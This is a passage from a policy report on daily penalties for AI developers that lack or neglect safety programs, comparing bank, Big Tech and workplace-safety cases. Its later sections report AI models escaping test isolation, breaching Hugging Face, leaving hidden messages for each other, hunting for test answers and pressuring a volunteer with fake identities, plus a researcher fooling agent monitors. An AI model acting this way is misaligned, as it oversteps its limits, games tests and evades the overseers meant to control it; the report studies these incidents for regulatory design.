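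It is also unclear how much laundering these programs prevent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of criminal money moving through the financial system. Ronald Pol estimated in a 2020 article that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs over 100 times what governments recover. Neither estimate counts crimes that people never attempted because moving the money looked too risky, or cases that investigators solved with banks' reports. Still, banks have spent heavily on required programs for decades, and no one has been able to show a large effect on crime.

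### Judging programs by whether they work

FinCEN has begun to move away from penalizing small failures. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they do not have to document every decision not to file a report. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform, which Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) describes as a shift in emphasis from technical compliance to effectiveness.

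The proposal distinguishes between establishing a program (designing it properly) and maintaining it (carrying it out). If a bank has properly established its program, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action over how the bank carries it out only for a "significant or systemic" failure. Examiners also could not substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's reasonable design, according to Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them as proposals.

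TD would have had little protection under this standard, since failing to monitor 92 percent of transactions is a systemic failure by any reading. The hypothetical developer, which wrote a sound framework but left its incident-response team unstaffed for 200 days, is a harder case. Troutman (2026) describes the threshold as a failure to implement the program "in all material respects", which could mean failing in every important part or in any one of them. On the first reading, the developer would owe nothing as long as its testing and security worked. An AI law that borrowed the phrase would need to specify that the complete absence of one essential function is enough to trigger penalties.

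The proposal would at least stop a regulator from fining a company $1 million a day over an unsigned training record. Penalties for trivial gaps push companies to spend on documents, because examiners can fault those most easily.

But judging effectiveness makes it harder to count days. Unlike a missing document, a screening system that falls further behind each year has no obvious first or last day of failure, and lawyers agreed on TD's start date of January 1, 2014. The law could instead start the count when the company's own records show that a manager knew about the failure. At TD, that could have been 2012, when staff rated the unscreened transfers a medium risk and an executive rejected their plan to monitor them. A company could delay the count by not looking for failures, so the law would also need a daily penalty for skipping the tests that reveal them.

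## Case records: daily penalties on large technology companies

European authorities have imposed or threatened accumulating penalties on Microsoft, Apple and Meta. All three could afford to pay for years and treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Unlike TD Bank's managers, who had little reason to expect a daily penalty, these companies knew that the authority was watching and when the penalty would start.

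### Microsoft and the interoperability order

In March 2004, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position. It also ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of work group servers, at a reasonable price, the technical documentation they needed to make their servers work fully with Windows (Commission summary, reproduced in EUbusiness, 2008). Work group servers handle jobs such as file sharing in an office.

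Microsoft handed over incomplete documentation. In July 2006 the European Commission fined it €1.5 million a day for 187 days, or €280.5 million, according to Out-Law News. DW puts Microsoft's 2006 revenue at €29.7 billion, about €81 million a day, so the daily penalty was roughly 1.8 percent of daily revenue.

Microsoft and the Commission then disagreed over the price. Microsoft at first asked licensees for almost 3 percent of their product revenue, and in May 2007 it reduced its European rates by less than the Commission wanted. CDRinfo reports that on October 22, 2007, Microsoft began offering the information for a flat €10,000, with an optional patent license at 0.4 percent of product revenue. The following February, the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the 488 days before that offer, or about €1.84 million a day. Taylor (2008) reports that Competition Commissioner Neelie Kroes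 said this was only 60 percent of the maximum possible.

In all, Microsoft held out for 675 days at more than €1.5 million a day. The timing suggests that it gave in because of a court ruling rather than the money. In September 2007 the Court of First Instance upheld the 2004 order, and CMS's *European Commission fines Microsoft 889million* notes that Microsoft soon announced it would not appeal. The new license came about five weeks after the ruling.

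The ruling may have worked partly by making the penalty more certain. Until then, Microsoft could hope that the court would annul both the order and the penalties. If Microsoft put the chance of that at 50%, the €1.84 million penalty for a day's delay had an expected cost of €920,000. After the ruling, the expected cost was close to the full amount. An AI developer with a plausible constitutional challenge would discount a daily penalty in the same way.

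In 2012 the General Court reduced Microsoft's €899 million fine to €860 million. City A.M.'s *Microsoft's multi-million fine is upheld by Europe General Court* puts the original fine at just over 2 percent of a year's revenue. Out-Law News' *EU court rejects Microsoft appeal against interoperability fine* explains that the court reduced it because the Commission had led Microsoft to believe it could keep some restrictions on rivals' products until the 2007 ruling. A regulator that tells a developer its incomplete safety program is acceptable for now could likewise struggle to collect the full rate for that period.

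In a statement that MediaLaws reproduces, the Commission says its enforcement brought a range of innovative products to market. The Commission does not compare this with what rivals would have sold without that enforcement.

### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

In August 2021 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Dutch App Store use other payment systems and refer customers to payment options outside the app. In December a judge let those parts stand but suspended another, which concerned Apple's commission.

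Apple's penalty began in January 2022 at €5 million a week, up to a maximum of €50 million. The Verge's *Apple hit with weekly €5M fines in Dutch dating app dispute* compares it with Apple's quarterly revenue of $83.4 billion. Each payment was less than 0.1 percent of a week's revenue, and the €50 million maximum equaled about an hour and a half of revenue.

ACM found that the changes Apple announced on January 15 only let dating apps express "interest" in using another payment system. Apple also seemed to make them choose between that and linking to an outside site. In February ACM also objected to Apple's requirement that providers develop a new app. On March 28, around the time the payments reached the maximum, ACM announced that it was assessing a revised proposal.

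ACM accepted Apple's terms in June. ACM's *Apple changes unfair conditions, allows alternative payments methods in dating apps* credits the penalties with forcing the change and adds that a new order is no longer necessary. By June, the old order could no longer cost Apple anything, so Apple had to weigh the possibility of a second round of penalties under a new one.

The weekly penalty of €5 million was tiny for Apple but large compared with the business directly affected. At its standard 30 percent commission, Apple earns €5 million on about €17 million of sales. Dutch users would have had to spend about €870 million a year on dating apps, or €50 per resident, for Apple to earn that much every week. So Apple was almost certainly paying more each week than it could have lost on Dutch dating apps. It was probably protecting its rules in other countries and for other kinds of app, which regulators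 might challenge next if it complied.

Apple dropped the two conditions that carried a running penalty but kept the commission, which fell under the suspended part of the order and carried no running penalty. This is some of the best evidence that the penalty mattered, since the company, the regulator and the apps were the same in both cases. The comparison is rough, though, because the commission was also worth more to Apple, which might have fought longer over it even with a penalty running.

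The Rotterdam District Court lifted the suspension in June 2025. According to ACM, Apple then had six weeks to change its commission or face another penalty of €5 million a week, again up to €50 million. ACM later postponed the deadline to April 2026 because Apple was discussing its fees with the European Commission. In March 2026, more than four and a half years after the original order, ACM postponed enforcement again, until six weeks after a ruling on Apple's appeal. It had still not charged Apple any penalty over the commission.

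### Meta and Norway's daily fine

On July 14, 2023, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioral advertising on Facebook and Instagram in Norway. Behavioral advertising targets people based on what they do and where they go. Meta did not comply, so the authority fined it 1 million kroner a day from August 14. ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* converts this to $98,500 a day and gives November 3 as the last possible day, so the fine could run for at most 82 days and total about $8 million.

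Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the daily fine came to 0.03 percent of a day's revenue. It was a larger share of what Meta earned in Norway, but the company doesn't publish that figure. Xinhua's *Norway's court upholds data regulator's fine on Meta* (2023) reports that in September an Oslo court refused Meta's request to halt the fine. Meta did not comply before the fine expired.

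In late October, as the fine was ending, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, decided to extend the Norwegian ban permanently to the whole European Economic Area, a bloc of 30 countries. It told Ireland's regulator to issue the ban within two weeks, as datenschutz notizen's *Meta's court defeat in Norway and the Europe-wide repercussions* describes. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) followed with an enforcement notice. In November Meta began offering users across Europe a choice between paying for an ad-free subscription and consenting to personalized ads.

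Judging by the timing, the broader order seems to have mattered more than the fine. But Meta might have made the change anyway, because it had announced on August 1, before the fine began, that it intended to start asking European users for consent.

Norway's Privacy Appeals Board annulled the fine against Meta in June 2024, so Meta owed nothing under it. Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), the board's annual report, explains that the law allowed daily fines to enforce ordinary domestic orders but did not clearly extend them to urgent orders in cross-border cases. The ban remained in effect. A legislature that wants daily penalties to back emergency orders against AI developers should therefore provide for them explicitly.

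### The threat under the Digital Markets Act

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, the first fines under the Digital Markets Act. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about offers outside the App Store. Meta had made users choose between paying and consenting to the use of their data, without offering an equivalent service that used less of it. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments. OPB's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025) describes these payments as unspecified.

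The legal maximum, 5 percent of daily turnover, would have been more than $50 million a day for Apple and more than $20 million a day for Meta, based on 2024 revenue. Apple's maximum was more than 60 times the Dutch rate.

Apple changed its terms in late June 2025, around the deadline. MacTech's *Apple announces lots of changes* (2025) reports that Apple relaxed its restrictions on links but added new charges, including an initial acquisition fee and a store services fee. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that these fees went far beyond what the act allows, because the act requires Apple to permit such links free of charge, with few exceptions. The Commission nevertheless imposed no periodic penalty.

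On August 18, 2026, almost 14 months after the deadline, Apple (2026) announced terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission. From October 1 it dropped the two fees and a separate charge of €0.50 per installation. Apple now takes 15 percent when an app links to the web for a purchase and 5 percent on digital sales in apps distributed outside the App Store.

How much Apple conceded depends on the baseline. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the commission on purchases through Apple's own payment system fell from a standard 30 percent to 26 percent. But Wolters Kluwer estimates that developers who had already accepted Apple's alternative European terms had been paying roughly 20 percent. The old fees on purchases through outside links totaled 7 to 15 percent, depending on the services included, and the new standard rate for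 those purchases matches the top of that range.

Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) finds that each time the EU required Apple to open part of its system, Apple did so but added new terms that helped it keep its market position. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the latest changes and promised to monitor them.

Meta added a free option with less personalized ads in November 2024, before the Commission fined it. According to BEUC's *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026), Meta made minor changes after the fine under the threat of periodic penalties. BEUC represents consumer groups and has long opposed Meta's model. In December 2025, Meta committed to giving users a revised choice from January. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this choice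 as effective. Meta (2026) wrote in its compliance report that the Commission had "compelled" it to update how it presented the option.

In March 2026, Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) urged the Commission to impose a periodic penalty after all. The privacy group noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also signed the letter.

### Which features went with compliance

| Case | Rate as a share of revenue | Limit | Act required | What stood behind the penalty | Result |
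|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2005–2007 | 1.5–1.8% | None | Complete documentation at a reasonable price | Court ruling that upheld the order | Acceptable license after 675 days |
| Apple, Netherlands, 2022 | Under 0.1% | €50 million | Removal of two conditions | Possible new order | Removed after the limit was reached |
| Meta, Norway, 2023 | 0.03% | 82 days | No behavioral ads without a valid legal basis | Ban across 30 countries | No compliance during the fine; new model in November |
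| Apple, Digital Markets Act | Up to 5%, none charged | None | Free links to outside offers | Further Commission decisions | Partial change at the deadline; new terms 15 months later |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act | Up to 5%, none charged | None | Equivalent service using less data | Further Commission decisions | Revised choice seven months after the deadline |

Companies that faced penalties worth a higher share of their revenue did not comply faster. Microsoft paid the highest rate and held out longest, while Apple dropped the Dutch conditions within months at a rate that was tiny relative to its revenue. Profit at stake is a better comparison, but it is hard to measure because each company was defending more than the product the regulator was examining. Microsoft's licensing income mattered less than its position in the server market, and Meta's Norwegian revenue mattered less than its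 right to run the same ads across Europe.

An AI safety program might meet less resistance on this point. Staffing an incident-response team costs a fixed sum each year and leaves a developer's main business intact. A developer would probably fight harder against a duty that let a regulator judge whether its next model was safe to release, even if complying cost little the first time.

Both penalties with a limit reached it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but theory predicts this outcome because a company owes nothing more for further delay once it reaches the limit. Apple's later compliance suggests that a regulator can make up for a low limit if it can credibly threaten a second penalty. If a safety program were missing, however, the public would remain exposed while the regulator prepared the second order.

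The companies seem to have obeyed some parts of an order first because those parts were clearer. Microsoft completed its documentation before it conceded on price. Apple opened its payment system in the Netherlands but kept its commission, and later allowed outside links across Europe but charged for them. Anyone can check whether a payment button or a link exists, but a company can argue for years about whether a price is "reasonable". A duty to keep two qualified people on call would avoid the kind of argument Microsoft had over its royalties, which a duty to maintain "adequate" incident response would invite.

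Even a clear duty did not guarantee honest compliance. Apple met its January 2022 and June 2025 deadlines with changes that looked responsive but kept much of what the regulators objected to. A developer could similarly answer an order with a safety program that exists only on paper.

A stronger order or a final ruling best fits the dates when the companies changed their practices. Microsoft changed its license weeks after losing in court, and Meta introduced its European model as the wider ban arrived. Months of accumulating penalties had not been enough in either case. The growth restriction on TD Bank was a similar kind of order, because the bank could not end it just by paying. But these orders tended to come late in a dispute, when a company might have been ready to settle for other reasons.

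### Bargaining and changed business plans

If the money itself drove compliance, companies should have complied soon after it began to accumulate. The Dutch case comes closest to that pattern, because Apple kept revising its offer during the ten weeks of payments. Meta's conduct in Norway does not fit the pattern, nor does most of Microsoft's.

Bargaining explains the two Digital Markets Act cases better. The companies changed their terms on dates they had negotiated with the Commission, which never imposed a periodic penalty. The threat of penalties probably strengthened the Commission's position, but the Commission also had reasons to settle. The fines, expected in March 2025, had been delayed amid a trade war with the United States, and President Trump had repeatedly complained about European rules for American companies.

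Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission settled these disputes in private. The Commission published no decision explaining why the new terms were sufficient, so affected developers and users had nothing to challenge in court. Bargaining over a safety program could create the same problem, and the people at risk would have even less chance to take part. A law could require the regulator to publish any settlement and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

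Changed business plans account for some of the rest. Apple had said in June 2025 that it would move to a single set of European terms by January 2026, so part of the August announcement was a plan carried out late. But Apple had announced that plan around the Commission's deadline, so the plan may have been a response to the threat. Meta's promise of August 2023 is similarly hard to interpret because it came two and a half weeks after Norway's ban. The public record can't show whether executives discussed the penalties when they made these choices, but internal documents could.

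### Penalties that start with an order

In all these cases, the daily or weekly charge applied only after an authority had told the company what to do. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a retroactive penalty would make a developer build its safety program before anyone checked. Microsoft paid a single €497 million fine for its conduct before the 2004 order, and stopping that conduct earlier would not have saved it any daily charges.

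The fixed fines under the Digital Markets Act come closer to charging for past days. The act's duties took effect on March 7, 2024, and the Commission fined Apple €500 million 412 days later, which works out to about €1.2 million a day. Meta's €200 million fine covered an advertising model it used until November 2024, or roughly €800,000 a day. But the Commission did not calculate the fines this way, and neither company knew beforehand how much another month would add to its fine. An AI model provider would be in much the same position under the EU AI Act, because the fine depends partly on how long a violation lasts but isn't set per day.

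As with the banks, the best-known cases leave out companies that complied before they owed anything, which probably makes accumulating penalties look less effective than they are. But regulators and journalists may pay more attention to disputes that end in a visible concession, which would make the penalties look more effective.

The violations were also unusually public. Dating-app companies could see whether Apple allowed another payment system, and consumer groups could click through Meta's consent screens. Both had reasons to complain and could tell the regulator exactly what was still wrong. People outside an AI developer can't see that its on-call rota is empty, so a penalty that starts only after an order may never start.

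## Evaluations: whether required safety programs reduce harm

If a regulator learns that a developer's on-call rota is empty, a daily penalty may make the developer fill it. The public is safer only if the new team would stop a dangerous model in time. Most of the evidence on whether required safety programs reduce harm comes from programs to prevent pollution, injuries and food poisoning. Some evidence from AI came in 2026, when models being tested at two developers and a government institute took harmful actions against outsiders.

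### Making companies manage their own risks

Governments usually regulate a hazard by requiring particular equipment, such as a filter, or by limiting the result, such as the smoke that leaves a chimney. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another approach, in which the government orders a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. The company chooses its own methods and goals. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mostly work this way.

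Requiring safety programs suits AI because nobody can measure a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, so a legislature can't cap it. Safety methods also change too quickly for a statute to list them. But enforcement is hard. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous.

### Plans to reduce toxic pollution

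Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, evaluated laws in 14 American states that required manufacturing plants to plan how to pollute less. Plants had to review their production processes, set goals and write procedures for meeting them, but most of the laws did not require them to carry out their plans. Bennear followed about 31,000 plants during the 1990s and compared changes in toxic releases between states with and without such a law. The laws reduced releases by nearly 30 percent, but the effect disappeared after about six years.

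Plants probably made the cheapest improvements first and then ran out of cheap ones. An AI developer's risks change with every model, so new planning might stay useful for longer. Planning might also become a routine in which staff update last year's document.

The 30 percent figure is less certain because the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A larger problem is that the result may not apply to AI developers, because the plants may have had a financial reason to act on plans they were free to ignore. A factory that studies its waste often discovers that it is throwing away material it paid for, so planning could pay for itself, whereas an incident-response team saves a developer no money until something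 goes wrong.

### Refineries, meat plants and workplaces

American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals have had to run process-safety programs since 1992, and the EPA began requiring risk management plans a few years later. Plants covered by the EPA's rule had about 150 reportable accidents a year from 2004 to 2013 and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. The decline is encouraging, but the rule applied nationwide, so researchers can't compare these plants with similar ones that had no program.

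BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was already required to run a process-safety program when an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. Operators had overfilled a tower while starting up a unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had started the unit despite earlier reports of a faulty level indicator, and that a high-level alarm then failed to sound. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating fewer offensive chatbot replies as evidence that its models won't help build a weapon.

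Food safety has a more hopeful record. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to identify the points at which food could become contaminated and to monitor each one. The share of broiler chickens carrying salmonella fell from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by 2000. But the same rule also imposed limits on salmonella and had government staff take samples, so the plants' own safety plans may explain only part of the decline.

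When the Texas company Supreme Beef failed three rounds of tests under the federal salmonella limits, the U.S. Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court sided with the company because the meat could have been contaminated before it arrived, so a failed test did not prove that the plant was unsanitary. If legislators want to penalize an AI developer for failing a test, the statute should make the failure itself a violation.

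The closest comparison to a penalty for a missing safety program comes from California, which since 1991 has required employers to have a written program for preventing injuries. In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organization RAND examined what happened after inspectors cited employers for breaking this rule. Injury rates fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years when inspectors cited a failure to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents. The researchers found no improvement when inspectors cited only a missing document.

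Inspectors cited the practical failures in about 5 percent of inspections and the missing document alone in about 20 percent. The penalty for the missing document averaged around $150, which may partly explain why it achieved so little. As with the fined paper mills, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The result still favors attaching a daily penalty to what the staff do rather than to whether a framework exists.

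### Paper programs

Many legal scholars doubt that required programs change conduct at all. American law often treats companies with effective compliance programs more leniently, but Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) finds little evidence that compliance programs prevent misconduct. Krawiec argues that courts and agencies can't tell which programs work, so companies adopt ones that look good. Anti-money-laundering programs have been required for decades without a large measurable effect on crime, which fits this view.

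The sociologist Lauren Edelman had described a similar pattern in 1992. Civil rights laws prohibited employment discrimination but were vague about how to comply, and many employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they demonstrated attention to the law whether or not hiring changed. She and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted the structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. This suggests that courts might also come to accept whatever frameworks the leading AI developers already have.

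Some structures do make a difference. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades. Workplaces that made specific people responsible for diversity went on to have more women and Black employees in management, while diversity training had little effect. This suggests that a named safety officer with authority would do more than a course that every engineer completes.

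Krawiec's argument depends on outsiders being unable to see inside a program, and an independent test can partly solve that problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes used to develop the attacks, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Outsiders could not have learned about the monitors' weaknesses, or how hard it would be for current models to exploit them, by reading Anthropic's framework.

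### Outside assessments of AI developers

Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to June 3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The highest grade in the index's safety frameworks section was a B−. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) describes the previous edition, which covered eight companies and also had few grades above a C.

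The experts advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework. A penalty for lacking one could affect those four companies if the law covered them. The other five had frameworks, but the experts found that these had "weak teeth". It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a deployment decision.

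Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A law that penalizes only broken promises would not penalize these changes. The index is limited because the institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and because its panel graded public documents and survey answers and could not watch a team respond to an alert.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". An inspector who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed these problems.

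Numerical thresholds can be awkward to apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that a factor above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A $1 million daily penalty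 should not depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Anthropic also controlled much of what these reviewers could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. An auditor whose findings may lead to a penalty would need access that the developer can't withdraw, and a way to give secret evidence to the regulator.

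The August report included an example of a missing function inside an existing program. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, which it had not noticed at the time, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. If a law treated that gap as a violation, the maximum penalty at $1 million a day would be about $330 million. Anthropic would be a good candidate for a reduced penalty because it found and disclosed the problem itself.

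### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another in a shared software store, and searched other companies' computers for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models gained full control of a Hugging Face server and later of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

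OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour it was available.

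A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Its *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, a model invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

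| Organization | First known event | Discovery | What led to the discovery | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 12 | July 19 | Security alert about unusual account activity | Monitoring of these tests; escalation of a warning in late May |
| Anthropic | April | July 23–24 | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Checks of internet access; live monitoring |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | General security monitoring | Monitoring built for the tests |

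All three organizations had safety programs. OpenAI had an incident-response plan, and its monitors read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work. Anthropic had one of the oldest frameworks in the industry. None of the three would have owed anything under a penalty that applied only to developers with no program.

They did not cover internal testing, where the danger arose. A developer might be penalized for breaking its own framework, but only if the framework had promised to monitor internal tests. The law could avoid this gap by requiring each safety function to cover internal testing and internal use as well as released products. If OpenAI had had this duty, and the days were counted from the late-May warning, the maximum penalty would have reached around $50 million by July 19.

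The incidents also provide rare evidence that a safety function would have reduced a specific AI risk. OpenAI ran its current monitors on the old records and found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Models also tampered with infrastructure over 100 times less often when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. These results come from the company whose conduct was in question, and it had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. They are still more direct evidence than any from factories, and they concern monitoring and containment rather than documents.

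Requiring more testing could increase the danger. All of these attacks happened during evaluations of a model's capabilities, often with the usual safeguards off. A developer rushing to finish a required test before the next $1 million penalty accrued might skip the check that the test environment is sealed. A law that requires testing should therefore also require developers to contain the tests, and it should let the regulator pause the penalties while a developer repairs the containment.

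Investigators also need to choose freely which dates they examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists June 26 to July 13 as the dates in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, July 7 to 13. Either way, their work did not cover the late-May warning or the week OpenAI discovered the attack, the two periods most relevant to its incident response. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major developers and called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst.

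### A test for incident response

An auditor could trigger a realistic alert at a random hour and time how long the developer takes to pause the model. A possible pass mark is OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts, which now requires responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI shut down its tests within an hour of a real alert. During the drill, the person on call should have to stop an actual run without phoning an executive for permission, because someone who has that authority only on paper may not be able to use it when a halt costs money.

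A single drill is weak evidence of how reliably a team responds. A team that responds properly only 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of passing ten drills in a row. An auditor would need 29 drills without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a team fails less than one time in ten.

A developer could pass drills by learning to recognize them, or by letting the on-call engineer halt cheap experiments while executives keep control of the flagship run. It could also respond quickly to the wrong problem. On July 5 OpenAI's security team opened an incident, blocked a known route of attack and removed exposed credentials, and the company soon rebuilt the affected system. This response would score very well on speed, but the responders did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, and by July 8 the models had built a new one. A better drill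 would give different teams separate pieces of the evidence and check whether anyone puts them together.

### A test for pre-release testing

To check pre-release testing, the auditor could have someone outside the testing team secretly train a dangerous ability or habit into a copy of the model, then see whether the team finds it. In a similar experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its internals or training data. An auditor with the same limited access might fail too.

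The auditor should also check that a bad test result can stop a release. The developer could provide records of a launch that its testers delayed or changed, and name the person who had the authority to block it. If every release over several years went ahead on its planned date, either all the models were safe or the developer was ignoring its testers.

A developer could satisfy all this by training its testers to find planted faults, which may look unlike natural ones, and then testing the real model with weak prompts and too little computing power. It could stage a refusal by scheduling a minor release for its safety officer to block. Even when everyone is honest, tests can become outdated. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become too easy for its models, so the company can no longer use a high score to judge how close the models are to being dangerous. Having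 a second team repeat some of the tests, as in the Gujarat audits, and retiring tests that every new model passes would partly address these problems.

### A test for the security of model weights

The auditor could hire attackers to try to steal a decoy, a large file that looks like model weights and is stored like them. The developer passes if it stops the file from being copied out, or at least detects the theft before much of the file has left. AISI's incident began similarly, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Since the OpenAI models reached an internal research cluster, some of the attackers should be AI agents that start inside the company.

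A developer could pass this test by protecting the decoy and the official copy while researchers keep other copies on less secure machines. It could also forbid the attackers to bribe an employee or go through a supplier, as a spy might. Someone who can use a model also doesn't need to steal it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a report that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented that. The auditor should start from a full list of who has copies or access, including contractors, and choose the targets without consulting the developer.

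### From a failed test to a number of days

A failed drill proves only that a function did not work on one day. The law could presume that the function was missing from the day of the failed drill until the developer passes a new one, and let the developer use its records to show otherwise. The developer would then have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly and ask for a new drill.

A good team will sometimes fail a drill by bad luck. If it handles 95 percent of alerts properly and faces a drill every month, it has a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year, but a less than 3 percent chance of failing two months in a row. A rule that imposes the penalty only after two consecutive failures would therefore spare nearly all such teams, while a developer with no one on call would still fail both drills. If the penalty were backdated to the first failure, the hypothetical developer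 could owe up to about $30 million by the second.

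## Company accounts: what a daily penalty would cost a frontier developer

A developer that failed two monthly drills in a row could owe about $30 million. Anthropic took in that much every four hours in the third quarter of 2026, while the smallest "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act might not earn it in a year. Whether a fixed daily penalty deters a company therefore depends heavily on the company's revenue.

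### What the leading developers earn and spend

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed, because it filed to go public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.956 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, puts the quarter's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion, more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the whole first half of the year.

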